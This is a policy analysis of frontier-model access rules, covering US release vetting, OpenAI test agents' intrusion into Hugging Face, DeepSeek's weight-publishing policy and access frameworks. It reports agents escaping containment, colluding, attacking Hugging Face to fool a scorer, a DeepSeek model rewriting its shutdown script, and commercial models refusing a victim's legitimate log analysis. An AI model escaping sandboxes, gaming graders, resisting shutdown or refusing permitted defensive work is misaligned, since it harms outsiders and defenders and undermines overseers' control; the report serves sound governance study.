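The effect on cyber defenders varied. Approved partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, but Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Partners who still had Mythos Preview, which was about as strong, could presumably use that instead. Defenders outside the programme lost Fable 5, whose filters already blocked much of their work. In a statement reproduced in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*, OpenAI said government gating keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, developers, businesses and partners abroad.

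Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its most expensive public model, although some customers will have paid for Opus 4.8 instead. Its competitors' models stayed on sale. But developers can also benefit from cooperating, because close ties to the government can help them win contracts and keep out rivals, as RUSI points out. A company may therefore accept limits that its customers would want it to resist.

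The national security benefit is the hardest to estimate because officials never published their evidence. Keeping a strong hacking tool from Chinese or Russian intelligence would be valuable, but GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do what the Amazon report described, and according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. The directive also barred the foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the fault.

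### The case for vetting and the case against secrecy

Officials can make a good argument for reviewing models before release. Most of the damage from misuse falls on people other than the developer and its users, so someone without a stake in a model's sales should be able to stop its release. De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, accepts this premise and points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that governments have reviewed technologies with civilian and military uses for decades. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass said the department had kept America ahead in AI while protecting its security.

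Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Days before the directive, Amodei had proposed such a power, based on outside assessment and with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic objected to the process, which it wanted Congress to set out in law. OpenAI accepted the limits on its models as a short-term step but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

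Critics were more concerned about unchecked power. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described a hypothetical case in which the administration secretly gives a new model to one political party before an election and refuses it to the other. The center conceded that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too.

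The critics had reason to suspect a grudge against Anthropic, because earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also celebrated the June directive. But officials restored the models within three weeks, and they also restricted OpenAI, with which they had no comparable dispute. The evidence is consistent with a real security concern that officials pursued more harshly against a company they disliked.

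### Whose harm the government counted

The government made Anthropic respond to a risk that the company had judged too small to justify withdrawing its model. Anthropic blocked the reported bypass and promised officials earlier access to its safeguards. If the next bypass is serious, those changes could protect people who have never used Claude. This time the protection was probably small, and honest programmers had their work interrupted more often as a result.

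The officials' account of the harm was also narrow. They cited foreign intelligence services and the risk of cyberattacks, but published no estimate of what the cut-off would cost customers, foreign hospitals or small software firms. They had no duty to consult any of these groups. A company might overlook them because they bring in little revenue, and a government might do so because they are abroad or lack influence in Washington. The June decisions therefore replaced the developer's partial view with the government's, which was also partial.

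RUSI contrasts the American scheme with the European Union's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office a published legal basis for demanding information, testing models and appointing independent experts. Outsiders can read those rules and object when officials depart from them. A public law can still favour some interests over others, but outsiders can see which interests it covers.

### The rules in force

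Officials finished the voluntary framework in August and decided not to publish it. Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) obtained an outline from people whom officials had briefed. De Mooy had proposed five questions that any such review should answer, and most are still unanswered.

| Question | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| Which models must undergo review? | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks; the framework defines neither term clearly |
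| How long does it last? | 30 days before release; there is no published rule for what happens if officials want longer |
| Who gets early access? | "Trusted partners", with no published criteria; foreign governments may or may not qualify |
| How can a developer appeal? | No published procedure |
| What will the public learn? | Very little, since even the framework is secret |

During the 30 days, developers are to limit their employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit near-final versions.

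The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. Officials can therefore review a hosted model, which its developer could withdraw within hours, but not an open model, whose weights nobody can recall once they are released. The exclusion spares small developers a burdensome process and preserves the benefits of open models, but it leaves a large gap if the concern is models' hacking ability.

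Secrecy also affects competition, because large developers attended the White House briefings while companies that officials did not invite still do not know the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the text published. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Center for American Progress article, noted on 13 October that the text was still secret.

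Taking part is still voluntary, and so is the accord that companies signed with Trump in September. But the government still has the power it used in June. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official on Trump's AI task force, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

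## The Hugging Face intrusion: harm to outsiders from an unreleased model

On 9 July 2026, the day GPT-5.6 Sol went on general release, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests began an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. A research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to sell did most of the damage.

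### A test that spread beyond OpenAI

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In its first account of the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it ran the models with reduced refusals and without the filters that block risky requests from customers, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The test environment was supposed to block open internet access, but the models got around that restriction and broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

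OpenAI had removed refusals from gpt-oss for a similar reason in 2025. Such tests lead to better-informed release decisions, but they are riskier to run because the company switches off some protections while it asks a strong model to attack software.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. Most failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents separate, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR. Greenblatt, who wrote the 2025 argument about open weights and takeover risk, is chief scientist at Redwood Research,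 an AI safety organisation.

### Established facts and inferred motives

Both companies' records indicate that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. In its full technical report of 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that agents had gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

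The known harm to Hugging Face's customers was limited. The company's 27 July reconstruction, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, lists five customer datasets that the attackers opened, all apparently related to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no sign that the attackers had altered public models.

The agents' motive is an inference. Hugging Face thought they wanted to steal the test's answers, and OpenAI at first gave a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI and studied transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents already had the answers but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer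 made no such check, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

Under either explanation, harming Hugging Face was not the goal. But some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, while others declined to take part. The reviewers took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their article, but the reviewers reported no important removals. The reviewers did not check OpenAI's report.

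OpenAI also made claims about what would have prevented the attack. It found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut a model's tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this attack. Even so, monitoring was the protection OpenAI could most easily have kept, because it doesn't weaken the model, while refusals would have spoiled a test of maximum ability.

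### The warnings before the attack

In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report gives a less flattering sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw agents gain internet access that the rules did not allow |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
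| 5 July | After the agents caused an outage, OpenAI took the affected system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 9 to 13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
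| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement |

Hugging Face contained the attack a week before it learned its source. OpenAI had records of its agents' activity throughout, but the monitors that watch models' reasoning were not running on these tests. The company accepted that some early signs could have triggered an earlier response.

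Similar incidents occurred elsewhere. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A testing partner had left an internet connection open by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute ran one fictional hacking scenario 122 times with agents that used Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, some aimed at real people and organisations, according to a report carried by Euronext.

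Anthropic counted three break-ins in 140,000 runs across many kinds of test, or about one in 47,000. The institute counted any unsanctioned action in a single scenario, finding ten cases in 122 runs, or about one in 12. The two rates therefore measure different things. Both show that harm from testing is not unique to OpenAI, but neither gives the chance that the next test will affect an outsider.

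Withholding a model from release prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still harm people outside the company if staff run it on computers connected, even indirectly, to the internet.

### The responders whose requests the models refused

Hugging Face had used AI to detect the intrusion and wanted to use it again to understand what the attackers had done. Its log held more than 17,000 events, which AI agents could analyse in hours instead of the usual days.

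The team first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because analysing the log meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, did not name the providers. The later reconstruction identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

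A filter that blocks attack logs will block them whether a criminal or a victim submits them. The attacker did not face this obstacle because OpenAI itself had relaxed the safeguards.

Anthropic classifies studying logs as benign use, so by its own categories these refusals were mistakes. The stricter filter on Fable 5, in place since 1 July, may have contributed. But Opus also refused part of the work, so Anthropic's usual remedy of passing blocked Fable requests to an Opus model would not have been enough.

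David Sacks used the incident to argue that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models readily perform (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His argument is strong for reading attack logs. An open model could do that job, so the refusal mainly inconvenienced the victim. His argument is weaker for writing new attacks, where an available substitute may be much less capable. Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

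One incident cannot show how often models refuse legitimate responders. If 1,000 response teams had sent attack logs to commercial models that month, Hugging Face could have published the same account whether the models refused five of them or 900. Teams that got help had little reason to write about it, and a small firm that got none might never have published anything. Anthropic's figure for how often Fable 5's filters act is an average over all users, so it does not measure how often they block responders. A useful estimate would need the number of responders who asked for help, the share the models refused and how long each refusal delayed the response.

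### Who paid and who had a say

| Who | What they bore | Their part in the decision to run the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rebuilt systems, delayed research and put its largest planned training run on hold | Chose the test and its safeguards |
| OpenAI's customers | No effect on their data or service | None |
| Hugging Face | Rebuilt systems, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists; staff worked around the clock | None |
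| Hugging Face's users | Had to consider replacing their access tokens; attackers opened five datasets | None |
| The maintainers of ExploitGym | Agents searched other people's systems for material about their test | None in how OpenAI ran it |
| Users of other online services | Agents entered four accounts and used two of them to support the attack | None |
| JFrog, a maker of software that OpenAI used | Had to repair flaws that the agents had exploited | None |

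OpenAI did not foresee the attack, so it could not have asked Hugging Face's permission. But it knew it was testing hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and it alone decided how much containment was enough. Its staff could weigh research delays against the danger to outsiders, but nobody in that discussion represented the outsiders. Anthropic's internal review of Mythos Preview in February was similarly limited because it was meant to protect Anthropic's own systems.

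### Emergency access

Hugging Face advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to vet it before an incident. This fallback avoids refusals and keeps sensitive data in-house, but it costs money. One reader of the company's account asked whether a firm without expensive hardware would be helpless, and another estimated informally that four small AI computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough. A small firm would still need someone who knew how to use the model. The advice also depends on developers continuing to publish the weights of strong models.

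Providers could instead recognise legitimate responders. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the intrusion, and encouraged other defenders to apply. But Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

Both proposals leave a problem for an organisation that discovers an attack outside working hours and has never applied for access. A provider could grant temporary access, but it would have to check the organisation's identity within hours, and a criminal could pose as a victim. The provider could reduce that risk by letting unverified responders analyse attack material but not write new attacks, since an impostor would gain fairly little from an explanation of commands they already had. Advance approval would still be faster, so an emergency route would mostly help small organisations that had not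 prepared.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the prototype and its derivatives in late July and restricted access to their weights. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. When a monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, the test had continued after staff looked into the alert. OpenAI is also isolating its test computers more strictly and writing clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run.

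These changes protect outsiders if OpenAI keeps to them. They are internal rules, though, and Hugging Face has no power to enforce them.

### Legal responses in the United States

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew the source. Delangue later said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. One of his readers answered that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent because the company's conduct looked more like recklessness.

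In August, fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details and Alabama's issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. Two members of Congress had cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a government order. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require developers to report serious incidents only if they happened outside structured testing. An intrusion that began in a test, as this one did, might not have to be reported. The bill's draft dates from 13 July, before the intrusion became public.

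### Does European law cover an unreleased model?

According to officials, OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In October the Commission sent both companies formal questions about security, outside testing and monitoring. It sent more on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

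On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, but it has not announced a finding that either company broke the law.

The main legal dispute is over Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. OpenAI never sold the prototype, so the exclusion seems to fit it well. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, considers the law partly unsettled for general-purpose models that companies use only internally.

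There are also arguments against applying the exclusion. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx notes, although OpenAI did not intend its test to take place there. Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce dangers that arise during development, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, so the company may find the exclusion harder to claim for that model.

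A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test and affects the EU market. This reading would let the Commission act on behalf of European victims, but a developer would come under the rules only after its model had reached outsiders, too late to require better containment for that test.

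## DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on publishing model weights

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't shut it down the way OpenAI could shut down the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, built its reputation on publishing model weights. It released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify a model, even commercially. On 3 December 2026, it stated for the first time the conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights.

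DeepSeek published the conditions in a 12-page policy summary on its website. It had taken the document down by the next day, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026), which worked from copies that users had saved. Guancha gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be revising the policy or may have dropped it, so the document shows how the company planned in early December to decide whether to publish weights, but it may no longer apply.

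### The procedure

DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service, through its website and API, and as downloadable weights. Each form of release needs its own approval, so a model approved for hosted use does not automatically qualify for download, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

DeepSeek then assesses the model in four risk areas:

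- Cyberattacks, meaning the ability to launch them on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risks, meaning help with designing, obtaining, spreading or using such weapons.
- Harmful manipulation, which covers persuading or deceiving large groups or influential decision-makers.
- Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals of its own and escapes human control.

These closely match the four main risks in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, so DeepSeek may have had European regulators in mind as well as Chinese ones.

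In each area, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open model and the leading closed models at the time. The result determines the conditions for release.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Allowed after routine assessment | Allowed after routine assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval | The same, plus testing without filters, considering a release in stages, and the ethics committee's approval |
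| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis | Barred unless the analysis shows a sufficient, documented safety margin and the committee approves |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek will not accept. The company took its red lines from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The analysis covers where people will run the model, who might cause harm with it, and what it would let them do. The safety margin is the distance between the remaining risk and the red line.

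Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek also tests the model without the filters that protect its hosted service, because people who download the model do not get those filters. In a Concordia AI test about a week before the policy appeared, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with filters and 40 per cent of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

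OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by training a test version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the worst-case risk of releasing the weights. News accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no such training.

The AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee must approve the weights of any L2 or L3 model before DeepSeek publishes them. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that release them. Each new model's documentation must list the risks DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for publishing. The company plans to review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*.

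### A model that excels only at hacking

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that is ordinary at most tasks but unusually good at breaking into computers. The scores below are invented, and DeepSeek does not use fixed numerical limits.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 60 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 40 | 55 | 75 | L1 |
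| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 50 | 65 | L1 |

DeepSeek's policy applies its strictest conditions to any model that reaches the closed frontier in even one area, so they apply to the new model because of its hacking score. A policy based on overall rankings would let DeepSeek publish the model after routine checks, because its average of about 52 is slightly below the strongest open model's 54.

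DeepSeek could still approve the hosted service if its filters and monitoring reduced the risk enough. To evaluate the weights for release, testers would switch off the filters and see what the model could do. If it could break into poorly defended company networks unaided, the analysts would have to assume that a criminal group could do the same with a downloaded copy, and that DeepSeek would never see it. If the analysts still found a sufficient margin and the committee agreed, DeepSeek could publish the weights.

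If they did not, the company would have several options, which 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) and Inc. Russia describe in similar terms:

- **Delay.** DeepSeek could wait, for example while software makers repair the flaws that the model can find.
- **Another version.** It could publish a different version that is weaker at hacking.
- **Limited capabilities.** It could remove the dangerous ability and publish the rest. Because anyone with the weights can train the model again, DeepSeek would need to check how easily the ability comes back.
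- **Hosted only.** It could sell access through its own servers and keep the weights.

Most users of the website would barely notice the last option. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside server would have to choose another model or do without. Inc. Russia names Alibaba and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as alternative suppliers of open models. If one of them had published a model equally good at hacking, DeepSeek's restriction would do little to stop attackers. DeepSeek's model would still stay at L3, because it would outscore the leading closed model.

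### How the policy treats benefits

DeepSeek began by reaffirming its commitment to open weights. It argued that they speed up research, help the economy and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. People who run a model themselves can keep their data private, adapt the model's defences and avoid depending on one supplier. DeepSeek also argued that open weights improve security, since defenders can use the models locally and programmers can build safety tools with them.

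Hugging Face's use of an open Chinese model to study the July attack supports this last argument. An expert quoted by KrASIA argued that defenders have "much more of an advantage" with open weights than when a few laboratories hold the strongest models. This argument is most convincing for defenders who have the staff and hardware to use the models. Another model that finds flaws may help an attacker more than it helps a volunteer maintainer who already has hundreds of unanswered flaw reports.

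How much the benefits count depends on the model's level. If a model beats the other open models but not the closed ones, the committee can consider the benefits when deciding whether to approve the release. At the closed frontier, the condition for publishing weights concerns only risk, so a large benefit to hospitals or researchers does not make up for too small a margin. DeepSeek gave no method for estimating how many defenders would use a model or how much damage they would prevent.

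### Comparison with Meta

Meta had tried to write similar rules almost two years earlier in its *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would consider a model's benefits as well as its risks. The framework measures danger by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Like DeepSeek's levels, this test accounts for what people can already do without the model.

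If a model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta rates it as high risk and does not release it in any form until Meta has reduced the danger. If the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops development. DeepSeek's policy treats hosted access and the publication of weights separately, so the company can sell access to a model whose weights it considers too dangerous to publish. This preserves more of the model's benefits, but safety then depends on the hosted service's filters and monitoring.

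Meta has since become less open. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, as a hosted product without publishing the weights, though it hoped to publish those of later versions. Safety may have influenced the change, but so may revenue, because customers can use a model with unpublished weights only through Meta.

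DeepSeek has the same mixed motives. Holding back weights would make business customers more dependent on its paid service, as Inc. Russia points out, so finding a model too dangerous to publish could also increase sales. Publishing has other advantages. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists geopolitical influence and a wish to undermine American laboratories' revenue among the reasons for China's open releases. The committee that approves DeepSeek's models includes people from the product and operations teams, who probably know which choice is better for the business.

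### Levels that move with rivals' models

A DeepSeek model can drop to a lower level without changing. Suppose it scores 62 for hacking when the strongest open model scores 60. DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval before publishing the weights. If a rival publishes an open model that scores 65 the following week, DeepSeek's model falls below the strongest open model and needs only routine assessment.

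The same thing can happen when closed models improve. In the earlier example, DeepSeek's model scored 82 and the leading closed model scored 80. If DeepSeek delayed the release for three months and closed models improved to 90, the requirement to document a safety margin would no longer apply, although DeepSeek's model would be just as useful to a criminal. The delay might still help if defenders used the time to repair their software.

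This leaves DeepSeek's policy open to the gradual escalation that OpenAI tried to prevent with its fixed threshold for gpt-oss. DeepSeek also has red lines that do not depend on rivals, but it checks models against them only at the two upper levels. The policy is therefore weakest for models slightly behind the best open one. Once any developer has published a dangerous model, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one without checking whether it crosses a red line.

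The strictest level may also rarely apply. DeepSeek's V4 trailed American competitors on benchmarks when it came out in April 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A company that stays six months behind the closed frontier overall never reaches the strictest level, however dangerous its models become. It could still reach the frontier in a single area, so it matters that each area is compared separately.

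There is a good argument for letting the levels change. As the marginal risk method implies, holding back a model that adds little danger mostly deprives clinics and small firms of something useful. A limit that applies to only one developer could also lead users to switch to less careful ones.

But a weaker model can still add risk if it is easier to run. Lv (2026) reported in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on 13 August 2026, the day DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro. The model's name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill 2,400 GB of memory, 30 times the 80 GB on the single processor that runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A slightly weaker model that fitted on one processor could give the same kind of help to many more people. DeepSeek's levels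 compare what models can do, so they would not reflect this difference unless the company looked at hardware separately.

The choice of closed model matters too. DeepSeek compares its models with leading closed ones that customers can reach through an API. Claude Fable 5.2 blocks many hacking requests, while Mythos 5.2, a less restricted version, is available only to approved users. If DeepSeek measured Fable with its filters on, it would underestimate the closed frontier in hacking, and a DeepSeek model would reach the strictest level sooner. Measuring Mythos would put the frontier higher, so a DeepSeek model would reach that level later.

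### Expert judgement and unpublished analysis

DeepSeek based its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. DeepSeek has not published a score at which a model crosses a red line. It must record its safety margin internally but does not promise to publish the full analysis. Outsiders will see the explanation in the model's documentation but will be unable to check the rest.

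This flexibility has advantages. Developers' tests go out of date quickly, and a high score on a hacking puzzle is hard to convert into a number of successful attacks. Experts can consider whether a flaw has already been widely repaired or whether an attack needs rare equipment. A fixed cutoff score would also give the company a reason to train a model to score just below it. A detailed account of how a model could help make a weapon might itself help someone make one.

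DeepSeek could keep part of its assessment private and still publish the level it assigned in each area, the date and the models it used for comparison. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these details, but outsiders could notice if the company had chosen an unusually strong open model as its reference, or had moved a model to a lower level shortly before releasing it. Guancha asked what DeepSeek would do when safety conflicted with its commercial interests, and without these details people outside the company could not tell.

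The policy is still a large improvement on DeepSeek's earlier practice. By September 2025 the company had tested its models for severe risks, but Chinese developers did not publish such results, according to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* later criticised the company for leaving it unclear whether it had tested its V3.2 model. Actualno cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6 per cent (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

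### Chinese companies and officials

Two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking ability. People can still download these models for other uses, such as translation or medical questions. But the models are also less useful to defenders, since a security team that tests its own network needs some of the same skills as an attacker. DeepSeek's policy allows this approach, but it also lets the company publish the full model if it finds enough margin, or withhold all the weights if it does not.

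The Chinese government has encouraged open models, and its support contributed substantially to their success. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that this support was not guaranteed to last. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified a longer pattern in which Chinese leaders favour growth when they feel technologically vulnerable and tighten control when they feel strong. On that view, the success of companies like DeepSeek makes stricter rules more likely. But Webster (2026) noted in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that observers had predicted a forced move to closed models since January 2025, yet the open releases had continued.

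In September 2026 a national standards committee, TC260, published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which contained the first official warning that the most powerful models can get around their safeguards and resist being switched off. The previous version, from 2025, had already proposed grading AI risks by a system's use, ability and scale. DeepSeek's three levels fit this graded approach, which lets officials tighten control over the strongest models without ending all open releases.

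Actualno calls DeepSeek's policy a direct result of the official change. The timing fits, but DeepSeek could also have been responding to European law, Concordia AI's test or the limits its Chinese rivals had adopted. Chinese regulation has mostly concerned online services offered to the public inside China, so DeepSeek's rules cover a kind of release, publishing weights abroad, that the government has so far mostly left to companies.

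*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight models, found no widely adopted standard for when or how to release advanced ones. It proposed basing levels of openness on demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. DeepSeek's levels depend partly on what its competitors have published. If Alibaba or Moonshot AI released a stronger model without a similar review, DeepSeek could publish a dangerous model after only routine checks.

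## Proposed procedures for deciding who gets access

Researchers have proposed procedures for deciding who gets a model that would give developers a steadier basis than DeepSeek's comparisons with its rivals. A release committee could follow any of them, but they differ in the evidence the committee needs and in who decides.

### Matching kinds of access to kinds of user

In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) criticized developers for making access decisions case by case and with little evidence. For example, OpenAI's safety framework at the time let the company restrict dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as trusted. Kembery and Reed proposed that every developer write a Responsible Access Policy.

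The committee would fill in a grid. The rows are groups of users: governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, researchers, and the general public. The columns are ways of using the model: a chat window, an API for sending requests, an API for training the model further, and a download of the weights. The committee would give each of the 16 cells one of three ratings: access is safe and beneficial, access needs more research, or the risks of access outweigh its benefits.

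For each combination of user group and form of access, the committee needs test results and a profile of the group's skill, time and resources. The tests should cover what the model can do under that form of access, because further training can undo refusals. A university laboratory might safely train a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch and intervene, but a thief could steal a copy that the laboratory had downloaded.

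The developer promises not to open a form of access without a clear case that it is safe. If the evidence is unclear, the committee can first let the group use the model for a sustained period through a closely monitored API. It also states in advance what findings would lead it to widen or withdraw access. Under such conditions, defenders outside Project Glasswing would have known what would end the restriction on Mythos Preview.

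After each decision, the developer would write a full report on its tests, the risks and benefits, and the circumstances that would change its decision. It would publish a shorter version. Kembery and Reed thought that publishing the rules would let governments and researchers check and dispute them.

The company still decides, and it may prefer a form of access that brings in more customers even if it also helps attackers. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) thought companies might lack the incentive to act responsibly when doing so conflicts with their duties to investors. They wanted governments to consider requiring good access practices by law and to work out how to help people who lose access. Such help could have benefited Legion LegalTech, which lost access to Fable 5 within hours in June 2026.

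The grid has no row for people who never use the model. The committee considers them only when it estimates harm, so a poor estimate leaves them out.

### Differential access for cyber defenders

Differential access, a strategy from June 2025, applies only to cybersecurity. It aims to give defenders an advantage over attackers, so the committee has to look both for defenders who could use a model and for ways to keep criminals out.

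The committee first rates the model's hacking skill on a seven-level scale from the UK AI Security Institute, which runs from no skill (0) through apprentice (2) and expert (4) to a well-resourced state (6). It tests several kinds of skill and uses the highest score. It then chooses a goal, such as removing flaws from common open-source libraries, and looks for defenders who could achieve it. It judges defenders on their maturity, meaning how securely and competently they could use the model, and on how much damage an attack on them would do to others. Then it chooses one of three approaches.

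| Approach | What places a model there | Who gets the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Promote | Modest ability, or ability that open models already match | Everyone, with subsidies or early access for defenders who would otherwise miss out |
| Manage | Enough ability that both misuse and defensive benefits are serious | Large software makers with few safeguards; smaller security firms and researchers with some; everyone else with full safeguards |
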